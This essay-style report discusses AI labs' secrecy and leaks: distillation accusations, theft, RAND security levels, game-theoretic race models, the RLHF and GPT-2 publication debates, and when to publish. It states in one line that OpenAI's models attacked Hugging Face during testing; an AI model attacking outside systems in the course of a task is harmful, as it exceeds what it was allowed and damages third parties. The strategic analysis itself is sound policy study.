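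The spokesperson was right that American companies also use distillation. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. His admission is stronger evidence than any of the accusations against Chinese companies, because it came from the person accused. Labs also routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the dispute is over permission and scale. The law offers limited help. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation.

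It is much less certain how far distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. The agencies say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable to train Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials accused Moonshot over the same model in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The number of exchanges doesn't show which answers a company trained on or how good its model would have been without them. The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it used its February post to argue for export controls on chips.

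Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' objection that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure leaves out the true cost of data the company obtained by distillation. But DeepSeek had said from the start that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure therefore greatly understates the cost of developing the model, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

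Distillation can start almost as soon as a product goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But distillation may become harder. In October, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic said early results showed that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If those results hold and other companies match them, Chinese developers' progress over the following year should give a better idea of how much they depended on distillation.

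### Accidents and theft

A mistake can expose anything from a project's name to its complete code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on the website GitHub contain unprotected secrets, such as passwords. An exposed password may give access to an algorithmic insight. They also warn that an AI assistant with access to a company's whole codebase could show employees work that the company meant to keep from them. After an accidental exposure, it is usually clear where the material came from, but not who copied it.

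Theft can reveal a laboratory's full method. In 2024 American authorities announced the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023. In such cases investigators can connect specific files to a person, which is far stronger evidence of a leak than a similarity between two models, but it doesn't show whether another developer used the code.

Few people would know about a successful theft. In 2022 two security specialists could not name a real case of anyone stealing an AI model, though one said a victim would probably have kept it quiet. Some intrusions also go unnoticed. An earlier RAND study found that after someone secretly discovers a software flaw, an average of 6.9 years passes before an outsider discloses it.

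### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but its ideas are also in documents, messages, laptops and the memories of its staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that the most valuable ideas are not necessarily the hardest to steal.

Stolen weights give a thief one model, ready to run, while a stolen idea may improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. According to RAND, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer who obtained two years of progress at once, or three halvings, would need an eighth as much computing power for the same performance. Aschenbrenner thought American labs' secrets might be worth a tenfold increase in computing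 power or more to China, which is about 27 months of progress at RAND's rate.

RAND consulted 20 experts, mostly in security, and listed 44 ways an outsider could obtain a company's ideas. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much in casual conversation or at conferences. They also thought even an amateur could exploit several of the weaknesses, because these come from a company's own mistakes, such as badly configured systems or poor handling of staff who leave. These are opinions rather than counts of actual leaks, but they suggest that a company with excellent computer security could still lose its ideas.

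The main remedy in the report is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets so that each person knows only what their work requires. Suppose a lab has five important insights and 200 researchers, each with a 0.5% chance of leaking what they know in a given year. If everyone knows everything, there is a 63% chance of a leak, and any leak can expose all five insights. If 40 people know each insight and nobody knows more than one, there is still a 63% chance that something leaks, but only an 18% chance that any particular insight does.

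### What protection costs

RAND describes five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable adversary. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Adversary it should stop | Main effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Hardly any |
| 2 | One professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
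| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and $10 million | Review of publications, rules on social media and travel, reporting of relationships, remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | No remote work on insights, vetting to government standards, travel restrictions, possibly living on site |

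Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier companies may already have reached the first two levels and could begin work on the third now. The fourth and fifth would change how a lab works. At the fifth, nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The lab would also have to keep its restrictions in place when a critical system failed. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that such a lab could "plausibly" stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

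The experts agreed more about these costs than about whether they were justified. Most of those with a background in intelligence considered advanced physical protection essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research, so the panel was better able to judge what would stop a spy than how much the protection would hinder a lab's research.

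Competition discourages companies from adopting security measures that slow them down, much as it can discourage safety testing. Aschenbrenner points out that a lab whose security measures slow it by 10% may fall behind American rivals, though the country would be better off if every lab accepted the delay. He thinks it is better to move at 90% of full speed with the secrets protected than at full speed with none of them protected.

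### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He pointed to thousands of employees with access to important secrets, loose talk at parties, and the chance that a Chinese lab would offer somebody $100 million to change sides. He expected that if the labs could keep their secrets, a few of them would pull far ahead. He thought leaks were the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

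China was still competitive when the 24 months ended in June 2026. CAISI tested some Chinese models that year and found them six to eight months behind American ones. Ruberry reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability.

This is weak evidence that the forecast came true, because Chinese labs could also have kept up without stealing secrets. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that China had stolen key secrets, and expected it to stay close with 80% probability if it had and 60% if it hadn't. Seeing China stay close should raise that person's estimate of theft only to 57%. Aschenbrenner would make the 60% figure much lower, since he doubted that Chinese labs could find the key ideas themselves. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how good Chinese researchers are, which can't be determined from the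 size of the gap alone.

The distillation cases support part of his warning, since they suggest that Chinese companies wanted what American labs had and went to great lengths to get it. But he worried about secrets leaving through spies, recruits and careless staff. Distillation uses answers from a product already on sale, so a company couldn't stop it by sealing its offices and vetting every employee.

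His forecast may stay unresolved for years, because nobody can say which ideas are the key breakthroughs for AGI until someone has built it, and a successful theft might never become public. A court case or company disclosure that traced a particular unpublished technique from an American lab to a Chinese one would be strong confirmation.

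## What leaked ideas do to the race

A leak can leave the leader less time for safety work, but the prospect of leaks can give every lab less reason to hurry. Which effect matters more depends largely on how fast ideas spread and who gets them.

### A shorter lead

Suppose a lab discovers a technique that puts it ahead, and its rivals would need ten months to find and apply it on their own. The lab could pause for ten months to work on safety and still be level with them at the end. If the idea leaks after three months and rivals take two more to apply it, they catch up after five months. The leak therefore halves the time the lab can pause without falling behind.

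The usable lead lasts until rivals either develop the technique themselves or apply the leaked idea, whichever comes first. If the idea leaked only after nine months, the leader would lose nothing, because rivals would get there on their own a month later, before they could apply the leaked idea. The three-month leak would also be harmless if rivals were going to find and apply the technique within five months anyway. So secrecy protects a lead only when rivals aren't about to find the same thing, and the leader may have no way of knowing whether they are.

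A leak can eliminate more months of safety work than it takes off the leader's lead. With a ten-month lead, a developer could make Aschenbrenner's six-month stop and still be four months ahead. If a leak cut that lead to five months, the developer would resume a month behind its rivals, so it might decide not to stop at all. Losing five months of lead would then have eliminated six months of safety work.

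In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom warned that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win while using any safety method that slowed it down or reduced performance. By openness he meant releasing code promptly and publishing ideas freely, but an accidental leak would shorten a lead in the same way. He also noted that copying takes time and effort, so whoever publishes an idea can still use it for a while before others do. In the example, a lab that published on the day of its discovery would still lead by two months.

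### A smaller reward for being first

Bostrom also considers how openness affects the reward for research. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have argued that firms innovate partly because a new idea earns them monopoly profits for a time. A rule that discouraged secrecy or patents could therefore reduce investment in AI. Lower investment would be a drawback for an ordinary technology, but in a dangerous race it could give safety researchers more time.

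Bostrom expects some investment in research to continue even when ideas leak. Firms also do research so that they can understand other people's discoveries, and many of the best researchers prefer employers who let them publish. A firm may also own something that a shared idea makes more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore profits from its own deposits even if every other mining company copies the technique. An AI company with many data centres is in a similar position, because a better algorithm makes its chips more productive even if competitors have it too.

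Openness can also speed up research, because labs repeat less of one another's work. Bostrom therefore leaves open whether a general rule in favour of openness would make AI progress faster or slower. He thinks a single developer that publishes more than its commercial interest requires is more likely to speed progress, since its choice doesn't reduce the rewards for everyone else.

An unexpected theft shortens the victim's lead, but it can't have affected how fast labs worked before it. The smaller reward for a discovery that leaks slows labs only if they expect future discoveries to leak too.

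### How much the prize speeds up a race

Gan calculates how much competing for a commercial prize speeds labs up. In the model, three labs pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capabilities research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, a lab that reaches the end of the period earlier is more likely to win the prize.

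Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, *H*, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^−*H*, so an *H* of 1.39 means a 75% chance. Delay can reduce *H* because it gives safety researchers time to learn things that make every later stage less dangerous. When all three labs race in his main scenario, one more month of delay would cut *H* by about 0.083, which he writes as 8.3% a month. If all three took that month, the probability would fall from 75% to about 73%.

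A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the cut in hazard is at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. The terms have these meanings and values:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of labs | 3 |
| *r* | What a lab loses by getting the same payoff a month later | 0.25% |
| *κ* | How strongly a head start affects the prize; each month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^*κ* | 0.075 |
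| *π* | The prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain | 0.5 |

The formula follows from one lab's decision in a level race. If the lab alone takes a month longer, it loses 0.25% through waiting. Its chance of the prize also falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, a relative loss of 5%. The prize is half of what the lab expects to gain, so this lowers its expected gain by another 2.5%, for a total loss of 2.75%. But the lab reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard, so the month is worth taking only if the whole industry would gain at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, from the same delay.

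Under a common rule, all three labs would wait together. None would lose ground to another, and the delay would reduce the danger from every lab. They would therefore accept a month's delay for a cut of only 0.25%, the cost of waiting. Gan calculates what each case does to the race:

| Case | Computing power spent on capabilities research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
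| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but a head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| They race, but a head start counts for nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The second row is closest to a partial leak. If leaks halved the value of each month's head start, takeoff would take 11 months longer. The common rule nearly halts research at first, but computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share of it eventually supports a lot of research.

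#### What happens if labs publish everything

Gan then supposes that every lab immediately publishes all its capabilities findings. The labs now share one frontier, so extra research by any lab brings all three to the end of takeoff sooner. No lab can get ahead, and the part of the hurdle that comes from the prize, *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, disappears.

Publication also reduces *Nr* to *r*. When labs keep their findings private, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the danger it adds. When they publish everything, each lab supplies a third of the research that moves the shared frontier, so its extra effort saves a third as much time and brings it a third of the added danger. The lab therefore weighs benefit and danger in the same proportions as a common rule would, and it slows to the same pace without any agreement.

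This is consistent with Bostrom's warning, which is about a leader losing an advantage it might have used to be careful. None of Gan's labs ever has a lead, because they start level and complete publication prevents any of them from getting ahead later.

Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short of this. If labs publish after a delay, each discovery still gives the lab that made it a head start. With his value of *κ*, a lab ten months ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 51% chance of winning the prize, and a lab five months ahead has a 42% chance. The leak in the earlier example would therefore remove about half of the leader's commercial advantage and half of its time for safety.

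But a lab that is level with its rivals can still gain a full five-month lead before leaked ideas start to help them. If leading labs are seldom more than five months apart, leaks that slow will hardly weaken anyone's reason to hurry. To weaken it, ideas would have to reach rivals in less time than the usual gap between competitors.

Labs might also publish some research and keep the rest private, and they would still have a reason to speed up the private part. Foreign rivals can read published findings without publishing their own. Gan's model leaves out these rivals, and he notes that labs sharing only within one country would need some way to limit foreign access.

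#### How far to trust the figures

The 75% probability is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and treats as the top of a range. He also assumes that racing labs use 50% of their computing power for capabilities research, and chooses *κ* so that the model produces that figure. The 8.3% hurdle therefore follows from these assumptions, not from data on how companies behave.

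If the assumed probability is 25%, the hurdle falls to 1.7%, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The common rule would lower the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. When the assumed probability is below about 11.8%, labs' impatience and their tendency to ignore danger to others are enough to push them past the 50% share. Weakening the prize would then do little to slow them, though complete publication would still make each lab take the full danger into account.

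Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, below that limit. Gan points out that his figure should be higher because it applies only to a takeoff at full speed. Even so, the gap between the figures greatly affects estimates of how much a leak could slow the race by shrinking the prize.

The labs in the model also earn nothing from customers during takeoff. A real company that shared all its findings might keep hurrying because better models bring in revenue immediately. Delay helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. In a version of the model without that progress, a slower takeoff only leaves dangerous systems in use for longer, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

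The model implies that the White House Accord won't slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much capabilities research to do. The Accord's audits could still lead labs to devote more computing power to safety. Gan estimates the effect by raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% at every lab. Racing labs put the rest into capabilities research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. With the same share for safety under a common rule, it would be about 4%.

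Voluntary restraint by one lab lowers the risk slightly less than that extra safety spending does in a race. If one of the three labs alone adopts the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%.

### When rivals learn only where a lab stands

A rival may also change its behaviour when it learns how far a lab has got or that the lab has stopped, even if it learns nothing about the lab's methods. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. It also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk disappears once both have stopped.

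Suppose that another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 5% if its rival made no progress, while the chance of disaster in that month starts at 1% and rises as the technology advances. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue until the monthly chance reaches about 5%. If both firms are still developing at that point, neither goes further, because each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and have no reason to continue.

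This argument depends on quick detection and on rationality being common knowledge, meaning that each firm is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Under those conditions, Fudenberg and Koh show that competition can push the technology further than a monopolist would, but not past the point where a firm would stop if its rival had stopped.

If detection is slow, a firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the rival may cause a disaster in the meantime by continuing development. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium. In one example, taking the unit of time as a year, a continuing race leads to disaster after an average of one year. Each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25% a year, and both firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Measured in years of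 current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone and never being noticed is worth 0.74.

In this example, endless racing is an equilibrium only if the firms take more than about 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. Firms that are sure of each other's rationality should therefore be able to stop even with poor information. If they notice very quickly when a rival stops, they go at most slightly too far on average in the model.

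#### Why better information can make stopping harder

The firms have much more difficulty if each suspects that the other will never stop. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. With the figures from the same example, its options have the following values, again in years of current profit:

| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | Stop now, if a rational rival will too | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race forever |
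|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 5 months | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, rational firms can agree to stop together, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would take too long. With a one-year delay, each firm does better by waiting until it sees the other stop, but neither is willing to stop first, so both keep racing. With a delay of about five months, stopping first becomes better than racing forever, because a rational rival would follow soon enough.

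So in this example, cutting detection time from four years to one would turn a race that might end safely into one that always ends in disaster. Cutting it further makes a safe ending possible again but doesn't guarantee it. When detection takes five months, the chance that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as about 75%, according to Fudenberg and Koh's result. If detection were instant, it could be as high as about 30%.

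An 8% chance that the rival is rational counts as middling trust in this example because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. If racing were more rewarding relative to stopping, the firms would need more trust. The exact percentages therefore matter less than why transparency can backfire, which is that it reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other side.

#### The difference from the 2013 model

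Armstrong and colleagues found that teams generally take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. In their model, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what its rivals then do, so a team that learns a rival is close knows that a small cut in safety could win the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, firms can see a rival stop and stop in response, so information lets them reward restraint.

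The 2013 model also assumes that one team wins everything and that the chance of disaster depends on that team's precautions. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms keep earning until a disaster, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. The 2013 warning therefore deserves more weight if you expect a single AI project to gain lasting control of everything than if you expect several companies to go on sharing a market.

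The effect of a leak also depends on what the rival learns. A lab has a reason to hurry if it learns that a competitor is two weeks behind, but it may be able to slow down if it has reliable news that the competitor has stopped. Rivals could draw either conclusion from the training figures that OpenAI disclosed in November. Steady improvement shows them how close OpenAI is, while a long period without improvement might suggest that it has paused, or just that its research has gone badly.

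Stopping is also much easier to trust in the model than in practice, because firms in the model can't start again. In practice they can, as OpenAI did when it resumed training after an 11-day pause. Fudenberg and Koh note that their limit on the race no longer holds if firms can resume. A threat to restart could make a rival stop early, but it could also keep both firms racing longer.

### Capabilities hidden until release

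A lab can stay level with its rivals in public while pulling ahead in private. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study this possibility in a model where firms can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen at any time, but only while the more capable firm is beyond what safety research can handle. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing together at the speed of safety research.

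Suppose a firm's profits rise at rate *α* with its own progress and fall at rate *β* with its rival's, and the yearly rate of disaster beyond the safety limit is a constant *λ*. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain pacing, because racing forever is worth more to them. For example, if *α* is 50% a year, *β* is 45% and *g* is one half, pacing becomes possible when *λ* reaches 2.5%. A less dangerous technology can therefore be harder to control, because firms have less to lose by racing.

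Now suppose a new model stays secret for a time *L* before release. A firm that breaks the agreement can race for that long before its rival finds out, which gives it a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If *g* is one half, six months of secrecy gives it a three-month lead. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't close the gap because both firms now move at the same speed.

Let *a* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ* and *b* = *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. When *λ* is between the limit for pacing and (1 − *g*)*α*, breaking the agreement is worth 1/*a* − e^−*aL*(1/*a* − 1/*b*), while keeping it is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). Pacing can last only if the second value is at least as large as the first. With *r* at 10% and the other figures as before, the longest delay that still allows pacing depends heavily on the danger:

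| Yearly rate of disaster beyond the safety limit | Longest secrecy that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | None |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 46 months |
| 25% or more | Any length |

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its pretraining. In this invented case, secrecy that long would prevent pacing if the rate of disaster were 3% a year, but not if it were 5%. Even when secrecy is short enough to allow pacing, the firms may still race, because both racing is also an equilibrium however long the secrecy lasts.

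Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their progress before release. An outside organisation such as METR could place evaluators inside each lab to track its unreleased models. For this to help, rivals would have to learn how capable the models were, but the lab could keep its methods secret.

The model also gives a reason to welcome the spread of safety research. If sharing it raised *g* from one half to three quarters, pacing at a 3% rate of disaster would be possible with up to about 29 months of secrecy, compared with 3.5 months before. A firm that raced in secret would gain a smaller lead, and it would give up less by keeping to the agreement.

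This version of the theory makes secrecy look safer than it is because it rests on the assumption that a model creates no danger until its release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing. If unreleased models can cause a disaster, rivals need to know about them for their own safety as well as to enforce an agreement.

### When each effect is larger

The amount of safety work lost to a shorter lead depends on what the leader would have done with the time. In the opening example, the leak removes five months. A leader that would have spent 80% of its lead on safety loses four months of safety work, but one that would have spent 10% loses only two weeks. Any extra time that all the labs take because they expect their ideas to leak helps offset this loss. If a month of that extra time is as useful as a month of the leader's safety work, the leak makes the race safer when the labs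 slow down by more than the safety work the leader loses.

In Gan's scenario, halving the value of a head start adds 11 months to takeoff, which more than makes up for four lost months. But the 11-month figure depends on the probability of catastrophe he assumes and on labs knowing in advance how much their lead will be worth.

The shorter lead is likely to matter more when a careful lab that is well ahead suffers a surprise leak late in the race. By then, its rivals have already built their data centres and hired their researchers, so they have less time to change their plans in response to a smaller reward. The stolen idea may also be most useful then, when the leader most needs time to make its system safe.

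The smaller reward would matter more only if labs expected ideas to spread quickly, almost completely and to every serious competitor, and if the prize depended mainly on having better ideas. If the prize depends on chips or existing customers, a company that has more of these than its rivals can share all its ideas and still race to use that advantage.

A leak can also bring new competitors into the race. In Gan's main scenario, adding a fourth lab raises the hurdle for a month's delay from 8.3% to 10.6%. All four labs then put as much computing power as they can into capabilities research, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 81%. A leaked idea could therefore slow the race if it spreads only among the three existing leaders, but speed it up if it lets a fourth company join.

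Leaked ideas can shorten a leader's lead and weaken its reason to hurry, but both effects are probably modest at present among the leading American companies. Their leads are usually too short to allow a long stop for safety anyway, and they keep enough research private to have a reason to hurry. The shorter lead is a bigger concern between the United States and China. CAISI's tests put leading Chinese models six to eight months behind, and a leak could take away some of the time American labs would have if they slowed down together. A Chinese lab that obtained an American idea without sharing its own would have little reason to slow down in return.

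## Deciding whether to publish, share or withhold an idea

A lab with a new result can publish it at once, publish it later, give it only to people it trusts, or keep it secret. It can also release only part of the result, such as the method without the code. To choose, the lab should first ask what kind of result it has.

### Does it mainly help safety, capabilities or both?

A lab usually has good reason to publish a test that shows when a model is lying, because it mainly helps safety, but needs to think harder about who would use a way to halve the cost of training, which mainly helps capabilities. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its 2018 Charter. It was publishing most of its research then, but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

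OpenAI did later publish less about how it built its models. But a company that wants to protect its profits would do the same, so outsiders can't tell how much of this secrecy came from concern about safety.

#### The dispute over learning from human feedback

Some safety work also makes AI more useful. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards aligning more powerful systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

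In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defends RLHF research. He thinks researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built basic solutions and seen how those fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use many of the same components. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thinks others would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable.

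Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and thought it had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training on examples of good conversations, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect.

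Their estimates moved closer when Habryka explained that he was counting total investment in AI of $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano accepted that figure and estimated that OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. Habryka thought ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, partly because it drew more companies into the race.

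The evidence about RLHF's contribution is poor. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, that seemed only modestly different, but other commenters noted that their training data might have differed too. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed was trained without RLHF and which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. But he was guessing as an outsider, and Microsoft may just have trained it badly.

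Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that developing something sooner has effects of its own, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. This seems right. If RLHF arrived a year early, safety researchers had an extra year to study its failures, but companies could also start making money from it a year sooner.

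But Christiano conceded that much of the safety work meant to build on RLHF didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size. Researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF. The extra year therefore helped safety less than he had hoped.

Publishing RLHF in 2017 probably sped up AI much less than releasing ChatGPT did five years later. OpenAI would have had the method even without publishing it. Habryka himself observed that, apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT. If he is right, rivals ignored a published method for years and became interested when they saw a successful product.

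### How soon would others find it?

Withholding an idea delays its spread only until someone else finds it. For example, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released larger versions in May and August. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

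Two master's students at Brown University then published a replica of the full GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training it at about $50,000 of cloud computing. The students had no experience in language modelling and took most of their code and settings from Grover, a similar model released by other researchers. They wanted to show that withholding GPT-2 would not stop anyone determined to misuse it.

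OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, though it admitted it couldn't know of every threat. The lack of such evidence could mean that the delay worked, or that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing. At most, the delay kept the full model from the public for nine months.

OpenAI hadn't released GPT-2's training data, so the students built a substitute called OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that the dataset was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month, long after better models had replaced GPT-2.

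Ben Cottier's study of GPT-3 suggests that a lab can reveal a lot just by announcing a result. A lab that wants to slow its rivals should therefore consider keeping quiet about both what its model can do and how it works. It should also be careful with training code, which Cottier found mattered more to small teams than to large companies.

Researchers can also use estimates of how soon others will find an idea as an excuse to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, say that researchers shouldn't justify publishing a dangerous result by saying that another group will soon publish it, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose three labs have the same idea, and each publishes because it expects the others to do so within two months. If all three kept quiet, a fourth lab might take a year to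 find it.

But a lab that holds back alone still gains only two months of delay. So it should estimate the delay twice, once based on what other labs will probably do and once as if they all held back. If the second delay is much longer, the lab has a reason to seek an agreement with the others before it publishes.

### Who could use it at once?

Publishing an idea most helps people who can use it but couldn't discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in the zone depends on what the lab publishes. An insight helps strong research groups, working code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

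In a race between labs, rivals that already have the chips are best placed to use a new training method. Publishing a method that works only on very large models helps a few competitors immediately and gives university researchers little they can try. Far more safety researchers can use a method that also works on small models.

If the lab is worried about deliberate misuse, it also has to ask whether publishing would help attackers more than defenders. Software companies can often fix a security flaw within weeks and send users the fix automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. So researchers who find such flaws usually warn the company first and publish later.

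This reasoning doesn't carry over to every field. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would be worse, because it would help a country build a bomb without helping its neighbours build better shelters.

Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often harder to defend against than software flaws, because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have tricked a company over the phone with an artificial copy of a chief executive's voice, and a software update can't stop people from recognising one another by voice.

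Detecting AI output is difficult too. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the text written by the full GPT-2. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 had written 100 of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 of GPT-2's articles and 495 written by people. About five in six flagged articles would then be human-written. OpenAI thought a detector might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

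Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase harm from misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the wider benefits of open science, which could still justify publication. They focus on deliberate harm, but suggest in an appendix that the same questions apply to careless developers. In that case, however, a remedy may be to fix the technology itself, and publication can let more people work on the fix.

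### Would secrecy hold?

Secrecy is a poor option if the idea is short enough to pass on in a conversation and many employees know it. RAND's higher levels of protection would make a leak less likely, but they would also slow the lab's research. A leak can also give the idea to one rival and still leave safety researchers without it.

A product can also reveal part of an idea. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning and showed users a summary. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor reasoning that it hadn't trained to look acceptable. Hiding the reasoning made it harder for rivals to copy o1 through distillation, but it also prevented outside researchers from checking the reasoning for signs of deception.

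Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model whose reasoning anyone could read. OpenAI's decision may have delayed R1, but not long enough for OpenAI to remain the only company with such a model. R1 also reduced the loss to safety researchers, who could study it instead, though what they learned might not apply to o1.

### What would outside safety researchers lose?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, was more secretive than most. It announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that it would keep research private by default, and its *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy covered its research overall. One reason was that ideas about how to align AI might also help people build it.

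In December 2020 MIRI said that the research it had begun under this policy had largely failed. It later turned towards policy and public outreach, which readers discuss under *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. The research problems were very hard, so secrecy may have had little to do with the failure. But outsiders couldn't spot mistakes early, and they still can't learn much from what went wrong. If the research produced nothing powerful, keeping it private also prevented little harm.

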